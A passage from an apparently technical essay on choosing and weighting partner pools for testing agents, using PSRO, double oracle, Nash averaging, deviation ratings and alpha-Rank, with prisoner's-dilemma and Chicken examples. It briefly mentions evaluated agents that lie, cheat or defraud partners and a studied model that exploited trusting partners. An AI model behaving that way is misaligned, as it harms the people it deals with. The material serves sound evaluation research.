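Suppose both players start with always cooperate. Always defect earns 50 against it and everything else earns 30, so both players add always defect. In the game between these two strategies, defection earns more whatever the partner does, so the equilibrium is mutual defection. The best response to a partner that always defects is to defect, which earns 10. Tit-for-tat earns 9 because it gets nothing in the first round. The run stops with only always cooperate and always defect in the pool, and neither responds to what the agent does.

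If both players start with tit-for-tat, they earn 30 each. No strategy in the table earns more against tit-for-tat, so the run stops at once with a pool that has a reciprocator and no defector. The theorem holds in both runs, and whether a reciprocator enters the pool depends only on the starting policy.

Changing the meta-strategy solver would not fix the first run. If the mixture puts weight $x$ on always cooperate and $1-x$ on always defect, then always defect earns $10+40x$ against it and tit-for-tat earns $9+21x$. Always defect earns more for every $x$, so no weighting of this pool can add tit-for-tat, even with the minimum weights of projected replicator dynamics. The same is true of any starting partner that ignores the agent's moves, because defecting against it earns more in every round and doesn't reduce later payoffs. The random policy with which Lanctot and colleagues start is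 such a partner, and against it always defect earns 30 on average while always cooperate earns 15. Random starts therefore lead to a pool without reciprocators here, although they were useful in Bach or Stravinsky.

How ties are broken can change the final pool. Against tit-for-tat, three of the four strategies earn 30. Suppose the run starts from tit-for-tat, the oracle returns always cooperate, and the stopping rule allows it to be added. Every payoff in the small game is now 30, so every mixture is an equilibrium. If the solver returns equal weights, always defect earns 32 against the mixture and is added too. The pool then contains tit-for-tat, always cooperate and always defect, which makes it better for testing than the pool from either of the first two runs. If the solver had put more than 5/9 of the weight on tit-for-tat, always defect would have earned less than 30 and would not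 have been added.

The two players can also start from different policies. If one starts with tit-for-tat and the other with always defect, and the tie is broken in favour of tit-for-tat, both players have both strategies after one round. The small game is then a stag hunt, a game in which joint cooperation is best for everyone but defection is safer. It has two equilibria: both players use tit-for-tat and get 30 each, or both defect and get 10 each. Researchers have treated this as a problem of reaching the right equilibrium. *A-PSRO* (2023) found that its method consistently learned the best equilibrium in an extended stag hunt, while other methods ended at different and often worse ones. Nguyen, Gu and Wellman (2025), in *Explicit Exploration for High-Welfare Equilibria in Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, skewed PSRO's exploration towards equilibria with higher welfare,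 meaning better payoffs for the players as a group. An evaluator would also want partners from the bad equilibrium.

### The same game with every strategy allowed

The four-strategy game leaves out nearly all the strategies a player could use. A deterministic strategy specifies a move for every sequence of moves the partner may have made so far. Over ten rounds there are $1+2+4+\dots+512=1023$ such sequences, so there are $2^{1023}$ deterministic strategies, or about $10^{308}$.

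In this larger game, tit-for-tat is no longer a best response to itself. A player who cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the tenth earns 32 against it, because no round is left for retaliation. The strategy $T_k$ plays tit-for-tat until the last $k$ rounds and then defects, so $T_0$ is tit-for-tat and $T_{10}$ is always defect. Two copies of $T_k$ earn $30-2k$ each, while $T_{k+1}$ earns $32-2k$ against $T_k$, so defecting one round sooner always gains 2 points. If the oracle returns these strategies, the run adds $T_1$, then $T_2$, and so on up to $T_{10}$. The finished pool has eleven members, and ten of them start by cooperating.

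The run retraces backward induction, which removes strategies step by step until only defection from the first round remains (Lindgren and Verendel, 2013, *Evolutionary Exploration of the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*). Every Nash equilibrium of the ten-round game has this outcome. Suppose an equilibrium in fixed strategies included some cooperation. A player who cooperated in the last round where anyone did could have defected in that round and every later one. That player would have gained immediately and lost nothing afterwards, since both players were going to defect in the remaining rounds anyway. The lecture notes *notes for repeated games* give the general result, taken from Osborne and Rubinstein's textbook.

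So the theorem guarantees that the finished pool can support mutual defection in all ten rounds. Lindgren and Verendel point out that people often cooperate through most of the game instead. A pool built for people's likely partners would need the strategies that backward induction eliminates. The run that starts from tit-for-tat keeps those strategies only because it adds them to the pool on its way to the equilibrium.

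Even that depends on which of the tied best responses the oracle returns. When a strategy plays a best response to tit-for-tat, tit-for-tat cooperates in all ten rounds, so only 10 of the 1,023 sequences occur. The strategy's moves for the other 1,013 don't affect its score, so $2^{1013}$ strategies tie as best responses. One of them cooperates for nine rounds whatever the partner does, then defects. If the oracle returns this one, always defect earns 46 against it and enters next, and the run can stop there with three members instead of eleven. When the oracle is a neural network, the payoff doesn't determine which of the tied strategies it learns, yet an evaluated agent may well create one of the 1,013 situations in which they differ.

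### When the run adds every strategy

The limit of $m+n-2$ rounds is of little practical use when $m$ is $10^{308}$, and some games do force double oracle to add every strategy. The simplest case is a game whose equilibrium needs every strategy, such as rock-paper-scissors. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) gives a larger example in which one player writes down $k$ binary digits and the other wins only by guessing all of them. The number of rounds double oracle needs to find an exact equilibrium grows exponentially with $k$. It finds an approximate equilibrium much sooner, since the regret falls to about $1/t$ after $2t$ rounds.

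In Zhang and Sandholm's main examples, the run takes exponentially long even though the equilibrium is tiny. In one game, two players each pick a whole number from 0 to $n-1$. The bigger number wins 1 point from the other player, or 2 points if it is bigger by exactly one. The only equilibrium is for both to pick $n-1$. The best response to 0 is 1 and the best response to 1 is 2, so double oracle climbs one number at a time. They show that players can choose the number digit by digit, in a game with very few states. With 20 binary choices there are more than a million numbers, and from random starting policies the climb takes hundreds of thousands of rounds on average. They also construct a general-sum game with the same behaviour, but only if the run starts from particular policies and chooses the least helpful equilibrium in each round.

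A cleverer solver can't avoid the problem in general. Zhang and colleagues prove their result for solvers that see only the payoff table by building a difficult game in response to the solver. Each new strategy is a best response to the solver's latest mixture, was not a best response to any earlier mixture, and beats every existing strategy. The last strategy therefore beats all the others, so it alone is the equilibrium, and the run cannot reach it any sooner. In a game of this kind with 100 strategies, the original solver needs at least 99 rounds to reach the equilibrium or never reaches it, while a solver designed for that game needs three. But the second solver uses payoffs from the full game, which nobody has in practice.

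Worst cases seem to be rare. Zhang and Sandholm write that in practice the method tends to need only tens or hundreds of rounds, even in games far too large to enumerate. Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki cite evidence that many benchmark games need only small sets of strategies. Fast convergence helps when solving games, but for testing, a slow progression like the one from tit-for-tat to constant defection may produce a more useful range of partners.

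### Cycles of strategies in Go

In the number game and the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, the long sequence of best responses makes progress, but other long sequences bring no improvement. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proved that ordinary board and computer games contain enormous cycles, in which each strategy beats the one before it and the first beats the last.

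The proof depends on how much information the players can send each other through their moves. Czarnecki and colleagues call a game $n$-bit communicative if each player can send the other $n$ bits while a win and a loss are both still possible. One bit is a choice between two signals. For any table of wins, draws and losses among $2^n$ imaginary strategies (rounded down to a whole number), where one side's win is the other's loss, such a game has real strategies that reproduce the table. Each strategy first encodes its own number in its moves, then decodes the opponent's number and plays to bring about the table's result for that pair.

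For example, three Go players could agree on opening patterns that stand for rock, paper and scissors. After the opening, the player whose pattern loses resigns. These three strategies form a cycle, although the outcome has nothing to do with skill at Go.

Go allows far more than three signals. A full-sized board has 361 points, so if the centre stays empty, each player can be given half of the rest, 180 points. A player can fill that half in any order without capturing or losing stones, which gives $180!$ possible orders, more than $2^{1000}$. Either player can still resign at the end. A table in which every strategy beats all those with lower numbers, except that strategy 1 beats the last, therefore gives a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. Tic-tac-toe allows 5.58 bits, enough for any table of 47 strategies. For computer games such as StarCraft, Czarnecki and colleagues estimate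 at least 36,000 bits in ten minutes of play.

These cycles show how slow double oracle could be when best responses tie. When only winning counts, every strategy that always wins against the current mixture is a best response to it. In the Go cycle, strategy 2 beats strategy 1, strategy 3 beats both, and so on. An oracle that always chose the least helpful best response could return these strategies in order for almost $2^{1000}$ rounds, filling the pool with players that have no skill at Go beyond knowing when to resign.

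### Layers, clusters and population size

Czarnecki and colleagues suggest that games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top. Height represents skill, and width represents the number of strategies at that level that beat one another in cycles. Few strategies are extremely strong or lose to all others, and many are mediocre.

In the idealised version, which Czarnecki and colleagues call a layered game, every strategy in one layer beats every strategy in all the layers below it, and cycles occur only within layers. This explains why training needs a population. If a layer consists of rock, paper and scissors, with stronger strategies above it, iterated best response can circle within that layer forever. But if the population contains all three, a strategy that beats every member has to come from a higher layer. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that a process that keeps replacing one member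 with a strategy that beats the whole population will reach the top, if the population is large enough. The population must be at least as large as the lowest layer it occupies if it starts above the widest layer, or as large as the widest layer if it starts below.

PSRO has an advantage here because it never discards a policy, so a complete layer stays complete. However, a PSRO response only has to do well on average against the current mixture, so it may lose to some members of the pool, a case the proof doesn't cover.

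Real games do not divide into neat layers, so Czarnecki and colleagues use a looser division called Nash clustering. They find an equilibrium among all the strategies and put those with positive weight in the first cluster. They then remove these strategies, find an equilibrium among the rest to form the second cluster, and repeat until none are left. Rock-paper-scissors gives a single cluster of three. In the three-strategy game from the double oracle example, strategy 2 forms the first cluster, strategy 3 the second and strategy 1 the third. If one player mixes optimally over an earlier cluster and the other over a later one, the first player does at least as well as the second. If a population contains a whole cluster, any strategy that beats every member of the population belongs to an earlier cluster.

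An evaluator could use the same procedure to sort a finished pool by strength and take partners from every level. The pool's equilibrium includes only partners from the first cluster.

Czarnecki and colleagues looked for the spinning-top shape in nine games, including Connect Four, small versions of Go and Hex, and StarCraft II. For most of them, they created about 1,000 players from standard search programs, varying how far ahead the programs searched and including some designed to lose. For StarCraft II, they used 900 agents from the training of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the game. In all nine games, the clusters were largest at middling skill and shrank towards both ends. Games designed for theory did not show this pattern. In Blotto, where players divide troops among battlefields, the clusters kept growing with skill.

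They also ran a simple learning process on the same players. It began with the weakest players and repeatedly replaced the oldest member of the population with the weakest player that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled. Above a critical size, almost all runs reached the strongest player. In an artificial game made only of cycles, no population size helped.

The way strategies were sampled may have shaped some of these results. Nobody can sample evenly from a strategy space this large, and search programs with different settings cover only a small part of it. Czarnecki and colleagues raise this problem for StarCraft. AlphaStar's later agents were trained to beat the early ones, so the early ones look as if they had been trained to lose, though none were. A PSRO pool has the same bias because its later strategies are also trained against earlier ones.

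### Whether the missing strategies matter

Nobody can check a pool against every possible strategy, even in tic-tac-toe. Czarnecki and colleagues count more than $10^{567}$ behaviorally distinct strategies for that game, and a complete payoff table would need a row for each.

Counting strategies this way can exaggerate the problem. Czarnecki and colleagues note that the strategies in their longest cycles are weak, aim at neither winning nor losing, and are unlikely to appear in human play. Testing a Go program does not require $2^{1000}$ partners who resign according to a code. The important number is how many of the missing strategies an agent might actually meet, and no theorem about the whole strategy space can determine it.

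Data from human players give a partial answer for chess. In *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) used more than one billion game records from the online platforms Lichess and FICS. They doubted that artificial players could stand in for people, because earlier work had found that a chess engine with limited search depth imitates weak human players poorly. They grouped players by Elo rating, a score calculated from past results, and treated each narrow band of ratings as one strategy. They then computed Nash clusters and counted cycles of three bands. Cluster size and the number of cycles both peaked between ratings of 1300 and 1700, where most of the players were. The simple learning process converged when its population had 50 or more members, roughly the size of the largest clusters.

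If this is right, cycles are most common among ordinary players, so they are not just a peculiarity of strategies nobody uses. The evidence is indirect, though, because a rating band averages over thousands of people with different styles, and no single policy plays like that average. Where the data held no games between two bands, Sanjaya and colleagues filled the gap with the result the ratings predict. Neighbouring bands are also almost equal in strength, so chance could produce some of the cycles.

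All the spinning-top results concern two-player zero-sum games, where leaving out weak strategies is at least a reasonable way to save effort. There is less reason to leave them out in general-sum games. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, for example, tit-for-tat counts as weak because a player can always do better against it by defecting at the end, yet it is much closer than constant defection to the way people often play.

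## Weighting partners by Nash equilibrium

A finished pool may hold ten weak policies and two strong ones. If the evaluator weights them all equally, the weak policies get five-sixths of the total weight. The evaluator can instead weight each policy by its probability in a meta-Nash, which is a Nash equilibrium of the empirical game. This weighting is well justified when the score is a payoff in a two-player zero-sum game, but much less so when the score describes how an agent treats its partners.

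### Scoring an agent against rational opponents

In the supply-chain game of the Trading Agent Competition, six programs run rival computer manufacturers for a simulated year. To test a new program, researchers have to choose its competitors. Some used the simple programs that came with the game, and others picked past entrants by hand. In *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of the TAC Supply Chain Game*, Jordan, Kiekintveld and Wellman (2007) proposed choosing competitors by stability, arguing that, all else being equal, a set of competitors is more plausible the closer it is to equilibrium.

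Their measure, NE-regret, compares an agent with the best reply to the equilibrium. Let $\sigma^*$ be a symmetric equilibrium of the empirical game and $u(\pi,\sigma^*)$ what policy $\pi$ earns when everyone else plays $\sigma^*$. Then

$$\text{NE-regret}(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}u(\pi',\sigma^*)-u(\pi,\sigma^*),$$

where $\pi'$ ranges over the policies in the table. In the three-strategy game from the double oracle example, the equilibrium always plays strategy 2, so strategies 1, 2 and 3 have NE-regrets of 0.1, 0 and 2. Li and Wellman, who use the measure to compare learning algorithms in negotiation games, defend it on grounds of likelihood. Performance against obviously flawed opponents should count for much less, they argue, because an agent is less likely to meet them.

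Jordan and colleagues analysed six programs from the 2005 tournament. They let each program control two of the six manufacturers, which cut the number of combinations from 462 to 56, and ran 2,110 usable games. In every combination of fixed programs, at least one player could do better by switching programs, but they found a mixed equilibrium, which gave no weight to GoBlueOval. All six programs did badly against many copies of themselves, so self-play would have been a poor guide to their performance in a mixed field. Jordan and colleagues described equilibrium as "at best a starting point", since a new program can change which mixtures are stable.

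### Copies and Nash averaging

Equal weights also have the weakness that adding near-duplicate tasks can change the ranking of agents. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which three agents average 86, 85 and 84 points over three tasks. Adding a minor variant of the third task changes the averages to 84, 85 and 88, which reverses the ranking. Partners cause the same problem when several of them play alike. An evaluation has clone invariance if adding copies of a policy does not change its results.

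In Balduzzi and colleagues' main example, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99% of the time. They record results as log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of winning to the chance of losing, which is 4.6 for a 99% favourite. The table shows what happens when C enters twice.

| | A | B | C | Copy of C | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 4.6 | −4.6 | −4.6 | −1.15 |
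| **B** | −4.6 | 0 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 1.15 |
| **C** | 4.6 | −4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Copy of C** | 4.6 | −4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the copy, every average is zero, as it should be in rock-paper-scissors. With the copy, B seems to be the best agent, but only because the agent it beats is now counted twice.

The equilibrium without the copy is $(\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac13)$. With the copy, A and B keep a third each and the two versions of C share the remaining third in any proportion. To settle the proportion, Balduzzi and colleagues choose the equilibrium with maximum entropy. Entropy is

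$$H(p)=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k,$$

which is larger the more evenly the weights are spread. Here it gives $(\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac16,\tfrac16)$. Each agent's score, or Nash average, is its average log-odds under these weights. A scores $\tfrac13(4.6)-\tfrac16(4.6)-\tfrac16(4.6)=0$, and so do the others. The method works in every two-player zero-sum game, because any blend of two equilibria is also an equilibrium and only one of the blends has the highest entropy.

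Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that evaluators can include every agent they have, since weak or repeated ones do no harm. This is true when evaluators measure payoffs, but may not hold when they measure conduct, such as lying. Suppose C and its copy are the courteous and threatening negotiators mentioned earlier, whose deals are identical, and the evaluated agent lies only to the one who threatens. Together the two negotiators get a third of the weight, and the agent's payoff is the same however that third is split between them. But its measured rate of lying can be anything from zero to one third, depending on the split. The maximum-entropy rule splits the weight equally, for reasons unrelated to lying, which sets the rate at one sixth.

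### Missing partners, ties and jumps

When skill alone decides the results, so that each log-odds entry is the difference between two ratings, the equilibrium puts all its weight on the strongest policy, even if others are only slightly weaker. In games with cycles, several policies share the weight. These policies must all score the same against the equilibrium, because otherwise a player would gain by shifting weight to those that score higher.

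Balduzzi and colleagues applied the method to 20 agents, including a human player, on 54 Atari games. In the evaluation game, one side chose agents and the other chose the Atari games that were hardest for them. The human tied for first with the best programs, which had seemed better than the human when all the Atari games were weighted equally. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) repeated the exercise with eight programs, then added two more players to see what would change.

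| Players in the table | Tied for first | Games with positive weight |
|---|---|---|
| Eight programs | A3C, Distributional DQN, Rainbow, Dueling DQN | Assault 0.36, Boxing 0.29, Breakout 0.26, Venture 0.09 |
| The same eight, a human and a random player | A3C, Distributional DQN, Rainbow, human | Montezuma's Revenge 0.40, Breakout 0.39, Gopher 0.17, Asterix 0.03 |

Each time, 50 of the 54 games had no effect on the ranking, and only Breakout affected it every time. The same happened with AgentBench, a set of eight tasks for language models. GPT-4 was first on seven of them, but the equilibrium put 86.5% of the weight on the eighth, web shopping, and GPT-4 tied with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Selecting tasks this way finds a strong agent's weakness but hides how broad its strengths are. Scores for conduct would depend on the other entrants in the same way.

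Equilibrium weights can also jump when payoffs barely change. Balduzzi and colleagues add a small amount of pure skill, $T$, to a cyclic game, $C$:

$$C+\varepsilon T=\begin{pmatrix}0&1+\varepsilon&-1+2\varepsilon\\-1-\varepsilon&0&1+\varepsilon\\1-2\varepsilon&-1-\varepsilon&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Up to $\varepsilon=\tfrac12$, the weights are

$$\left(\frac{1+\varepsilon}{3},\ \frac{1-2\varepsilon}{3},\ \frac{1+\varepsilon}{3}\right),$$

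and above it they are $(1,0,0)$. At $\varepsilon=0.49$, policies 1 and 3 each have just under half the weight. At $\varepsilon=0.51$, policy 1 has all of it. Between those two points, policy 1's chance of beating policy 3 has gone from 49.5% to 50.5%, a difference that an estimate from simulation could easily miss. An agent that cheats policy 3 every time and nobody else would see its measured rate of cheating fall from about 50% to zero.

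The jump matters little for playing the game well. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that if every entry in the table is accurate to within $\delta$, an opponent can gain at most $\delta$ by deviating from the estimated equilibrium. Either set of weights is therefore a good strategy near $\varepsilon=\tfrac12$, but the two sets produce very different tests. Smoother rules, such as best responses with added noise, lose the invariance to copies, according to Balduzzi and colleagues.

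### More than one equilibrium

General-sum games such as Bach or Stravinsky can have several equilibria with different outcomes, so the evaluator has to choose among them. Standard software quickly solves two-player zero-sum games, but no known method efficiently finds even one equilibrium in every general-sum game. Li and Wellman search for the maximum-entropy equilibrium with a program that decides which policies the equilibrium uses, requiring each of them to earn the highest payoff. The number of possible selections doubles with each added policy, so they recommend the approach only for two-player tables of modest size. Several equilibria may also tie for maximum entropy.

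Entropy also stops protecting against copies. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, show this with Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other:

| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Straight** | 1, −1 | −12, −12 |

The game has two equilibria in which one driver swerves and the other goes straight, and a third that is mixed. If the other driver swerves with probability $q$, swerving earns $-(1-q)$ and going straight earns $q-12(1-q)$. These payoffs are equal at $q=\tfrac{11}{12}$, where each driver's expected payoff is $-\tfrac1{12}$. The maximum-entropy rule selects the mixed equilibrium because its entropy over both players is 0.574, while the other two have zero entropy.

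Suppose both players now have a second copy of "straight". In the mixed equilibrium, each driver goes straight with a probability of only $\tfrac1{12}$, and splitting that between the copies raises the total entropy to 0.689. In the other two equilibria, the driver who goes straight can split evenly between the copies, which gives $\ln 2=0.693$. The mixed equilibrium now has the lowest entropy of the three. Duplicating one policy would therefore change the test partner from one who swerves eleven times in twelve to one who always swerves or one who never does.

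The ten-round prisoner's dilemma with four strategies, the example used for the convergence theorem, has this problem too. Its symmetric equilibria fall into three types. Where a type allows a range of weights, the table gives the weights with the highest entropy.

| Equilibrium | Always cooperate | Always defect | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure defection | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
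| Mostly defection | 0 | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Cooperation | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The cooperative equilibrium has the highest entropy, so the maximum-entropy rule gives the defector zero weight. No symmetric equilibrium gives weight to both the defector and the unconditional cooperator, because whenever the defector has any weight, tit-for-tat earns more than always cooperate. It does better against the defector and equally well against every other partner. A test with these weights can therefore detect an agent that exploits harmless partners or one that lets a defector exploit it, but not both.

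Tit-for-tat and grim trigger have identical payoffs in this game, so they are duplicates in the payoff table. Without grim trigger, the maximum-entropy weights would be 4/9 on always cooperate and 5/9 on tit-for-tat. Always defect would then earn 30, the same as the others, and have an NE-regret of 0. Adding grim trigger reduces the weight on always cooperate to 1/3, which lowers always defect's payoff to 26 and raises its NE-regret to 4, even though the table contains no new kind of opponent.

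### Ratings that ignore copies in larger games

Liu and colleagues wanted an equilibrium rating for language models on public leaderboards, where users submit prompts and judge the answers. These leaderboards often use Elo ratings, which reflect average performance over the prompts users happen to send. In a simulation, they gave each model a level of ability in several skills and each prompt a mixture of required skills. They repeatedly added a new model that ranked first under the current ratings. Under Elo, the models increasingly specialised in the skill most common among the prompts, and adding prompts that best separated the existing models made this worse. Under equilibrium ratings, improvement shifted from one skill to another and the models stayed well-rounded. An agent trained to score well on an equally weighted partner pool could similarly overspecialise in handling the most common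 kind of partner.

The rating comes from a three-player game. A "king" and a "rebel" each choose a model, and the third player chooses a prompt. The king earns up to 1 point if its model gives the better answer and loses up to 1 if it gives the worse one. The rebel gets the opposite, except that it loses 1 for choosing the king's model. The prompt player earns more the further apart the two answers are. A model's rating is the change in the king's payoff from switching to that model while the other players keep their equilibrium strategies.

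To choose among equilibria, they start from a spread-out mixture for each player and gradually remove noise from the players' choices. At noise level $\tau$, player $i$ chooses strategy $a$ with probability

$$x_i(a)\ \propto\ t_i(a)\,e^{u_i(a,x_{-i})/\tau},$$

where $t_i$ is the starting mixture. At high $\tau$ the players stay close to $t_i$, and as $\tau$ falls towards zero they approach a Nash equilibrium. An evenly spread starting mixture would be sensitive to copies. With two copies of "straight" in Chicken, for instance, it would go straight two thirds of the time.

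They avoid this with affinity entropy, which takes account of how similar strategies are. Let $K$ be a table of similarities from 0 to 1, with 1 for exact copies. Dividing each column of $K$ by its length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) gives a matrix $U$. In the version they used for their experiments, the affinity entropy of a mixture $x$ is

$$H_a(x)=1-\sum_i (Ux)_i^2.$$

If strategies are either exact copies or entirely different, this reduces to $1-\sum_c X_c^2$, where $X_c$ is the total weight on group $c$ of identical strategies. The number of copies in a group no longer matters. In Chicken, the maximum puts half the weight on swerving and half on going straight, however many times "straight" appears, so the procedure still reaches the mixed equilibrium.

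Liu and colleagues measure how similar two strategies are by averaging the squared difference in their payoffs over everything the other players might do. An evaluator concerned with conduct could compare behaviour instead, so that a courteous negotiator and a threatening one with the same payoffs no longer count as copies. This would require deciding which differences in behaviour matter.

They tested the ratings on 17 models and 500 prompts, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. They then added up to 500 copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. Its Elo rank fell sharply after 250 copies, while its equilibrium rank stayed first. The ranking is weak evidence of which model is best, because the judge was also the top-ranked model. But the stability under copying doesn't depend on which model is the judge. The guarantee no longer applies when the copies are slightly altered, though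 the ranks deteriorated gradually in that case.

In the same game, the ratings depend on which equilibrium is chosen. The game has 80 equilibria in which nobody randomises, and each uses a single prompt. Liu and colleagues also computed 128 approximate mixed equilibria, each with different ratings. The one their procedure selected was the safest of the 128 for players who can't be sure which equilibrium the others expect, which is a sensible reason for a player to choose it. But an evaluator may want to know what happens when an agent and its partner expect different equilibria.

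### Deviation ratings

Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, avoid choosing an equilibrium. They use coarse correlated equilibria, which are easiest to picture with a mediator who draws a combination of strategies, one for each player. Before the draw, each player either agrees to follow it or commits to a fixed strategy. The draw is an equilibrium if nobody gains by committing. Write $\sigma(a)$ for the probability of combination $a$ and $G_p$ for player $p$'s payoff. The gain from committing to strategy $a_p'$ is

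$$\delta_p(a_p')=\sum_a\sigma(a)\bigl[G_p(a_p',a_{-p})-G_p(a)\bigr].$$

The method looks for the draw that players would least like to leave:

1. Choose $\sigma$ to make the largest gain, over all players and strategies, as small as possible.
2. Give that gain as a rating to every strategy that can't be pushed any lower, and fix those gains.
3. Repeat with the remaining strategies until all have ratings.

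Each round is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. Ratings are never above zero, and several draws may produce the same ratings. Copying a strategy only duplicates an existing constraint, so it doesn't change the ratings. In two-player zero-sum games, the ratings equal Nash averages up to a constant.

In the four-strategy prisoner's dilemma, the best draw has both players reciprocate (with tit-for-tat or grim trigger) about 40% of the time. Otherwise one player always defects and the other always cooperates, and each player is equally likely to be the defector.

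| Choice before the draw | Expected payoff | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the draw | 26.98 | |
| Always defect | 23.66 | −3.32 |
| Tit-for-tat or grim trigger | 23.66 | −3.32 |
| Always cooperate | 20.94 | −6.04 |

The first round fixes the ratings of the constant defector and both reciprocators, and the second fixes the unconditional cooperator's. Removing grim trigger leaves the other ratings unchanged, as clone invariance requires. But the constant defector gets the same rating as the reciprocators because the ratings measure payoffs, not whether a strategy is a good partner or behaves well.

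Using the draw as partner weights would give about 30% to the defector, 30% to the unconditional cooperator and 40% to the reciprocators, a better range than any symmetric Nash equilibrium of this game offers. But it would also bring back the ambiguity, because the method doesn't determine how to split that 40% between tit-for-tat and grim trigger. An agent that defects once by accident can recover with tit-for-tat but not with grim trigger, so its measured behavior would depend on which of the equally good draws the software returned.

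Marris and colleagues applied deviation ratings to results from LiveBench, a set of 18 tasks for language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o tied for first, each with a different strength. Marris and colleagues also tried using the ratings to improve a small pool of random policies, repeatedly replacing the lowest-rated quarter with new random ones. In a zero-sum game, both deviation ratings and equal-weight averages brought the pool closer to an equilibrium of the full game, but only deviation ratings did so in a general-sum game. This supports using deviation ratings to build pools, at least when the aim is solution coverage.

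### Voting instead of payoffs

Lanctot, Larson and colleagues argue against evaluations that ignore copied tasks, because an evaluator may repeat a task deliberately to give it more weight. They treat each task as a voter that ranks the agents, and combine the rankings with an election rule. If partners replaced tasks, each partner would rank the agents by how they treated it. The evaluator would decide how many votes each partner gets, and scores on different scales would not have to be converted to a common unit.

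On the Atari data, all nine election rules they tried ranked Rainbow first, and adding the human and the random player hardly changed the order of the original eight agents. They favour maximal lotteries. For each pair of agents, this rule counts how many more voters prefer one to the other, treats the margins as payoffs in a zero-sum game, and solves for the equilibrium. The result doesn't change when agents are duplicated, but it does when voters are. Liu and colleagues consider protection against duplicate agents alone inadequate for public leaderboards, where anyone can duplicate voters by submitting the same prompt hundreds of times. This is less of a concern for an evaluator who controls the pool.

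Rankings lose information that matters for safety. Suppose agent X is slightly more helpful than agent Y to six of ten partners but defrauds the other four. With one vote per partner, X wins six to four. *Nash without Numbers* (2026) keeps a little more information by giving each agent one of four grades on each Atari game. An adversary then chooses the games, as in Nash averaging, and Rainbow still ranks first alone instead of tying with three other agents.

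Copies still cause problems in practice. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) tested ranking methods that choose which task to sample next, and adding eight near-copies to a group of eight agents generally made the ranking of the original eight less accurate. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) estimates a separate payoff table and equilibrium for each context, instead of using one set of weights everywhere. A partner pool could then weight partners differently for a price negotiation and a shared repair job.

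### Partners that rational players would not choose

GoBlueOval is a counterexample to the argument that irrational partners can be left out because an agent will seldom meet them. It got no weight in the equilibrium of the 2005 programs, but a research group had entered it in the tournament, where it reached the quarter-finals and real competitors had to play it. Li and Wellman write that an evaluator with reason to expect opponents with particular flaws should use a solution concept that reflects those flaws. There is nearly always such a reason for agents that deal with the public, because their partners will include inexperienced people, outdated programs and other agents with faults.

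A partner's equilibrium weight depends only on how well the partner does for itself. It doesn't measure how often an agent will meet that partner or what could go wrong when it does, and even a rare partner can matter if the harm is serious. A person who trusts everyone does poorly in a market full of cheats and so gets no weight, even though an unscrupulous agent would harm that person most. The model that Das and Dube studied exploited this kind of partner.

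Part of the problem is that the table records payoffs. An evaluator could fill it with conduct instead and let an adversary choose the partners with whom agents behave worst. Suppose agent X behaves acceptably with everyone except unconditional cooperators, and agent Y with everyone except constant defectors:

| | Always cooperate | Always defect | Tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
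| **Y** | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The adversary's equilibrium puts half the weight on each of the first two partners, so each agent's fault lowers its score to 1/2. The unconditional cooperator now gets weight because one of the agents mistreats it. But an agent's score still depends on which other agents are in the table. If a third agent behaves acceptably with all three partners, every set of weights becomes an equilibrium choice for the adversary. The maximum-entropy rule then gives each partner a third of the weight, which raises the scores of X and Y to 2/3 although neither agent has changed.

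An evaluator can avoid that dependence by fixing the weights before seeing the agents, or by reporting each agent's worst result alongside its average. Equilibrium weights are still useful for measuring how an agent performs against competent, self-interested opponents. In a safety test, an equilibrium weight of zero is not a reason to drop a partner.

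## Weighting partners by α-Rank

α-Rank replaces equilibrium with a model of imitation. Picture a population whose members all use the same policy until one of them switches to another at random. The new policy either spreads to everyone or dies out, and later another member switches. The α-Rank weight of a policy is the share of time that the population spends using it. Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, proposed the method for ranking agents, but the shares add up to one, so an evaluator can also use them as partner weights. Marris and colleagues class α-Rank as a mass rating, because a policy's score is its probability in a distribution and not the payoff it earns.

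### From one mutant to a set of weights

The simplest version has a single population of $m$ members and covers symmetric two-player games. Suppose everyone uses policy $\sigma$.

1. One member, the mutant, switches to a policy $\tau$ drawn at random from the rest of the pool, with equal chances for each.
2. Pairs of members then meet at random, and one may copy the other. Let $M(\tau,\sigma)$ be what $\tau$ earns against $\sigma$, and let $\Delta=M(\tau,\sigma)-M(\sigma,\tau)$. A user of $\sigma$ who meets a user of $\tau$ copies $\tau$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-\alpha\Delta})$.
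3. The copying continues until everyone uses the same policy again. Mutations are so rare that no third policy appears in the meantime. The probability that $\tau$ takes over is the fixation probability,
$$\rho_{\sigma\tau}=\frac{1-e^{-\alpha\Delta}}{1-e^{-m\alpha\Delta}},$$
or $1/m$ if $\Delta=0$.
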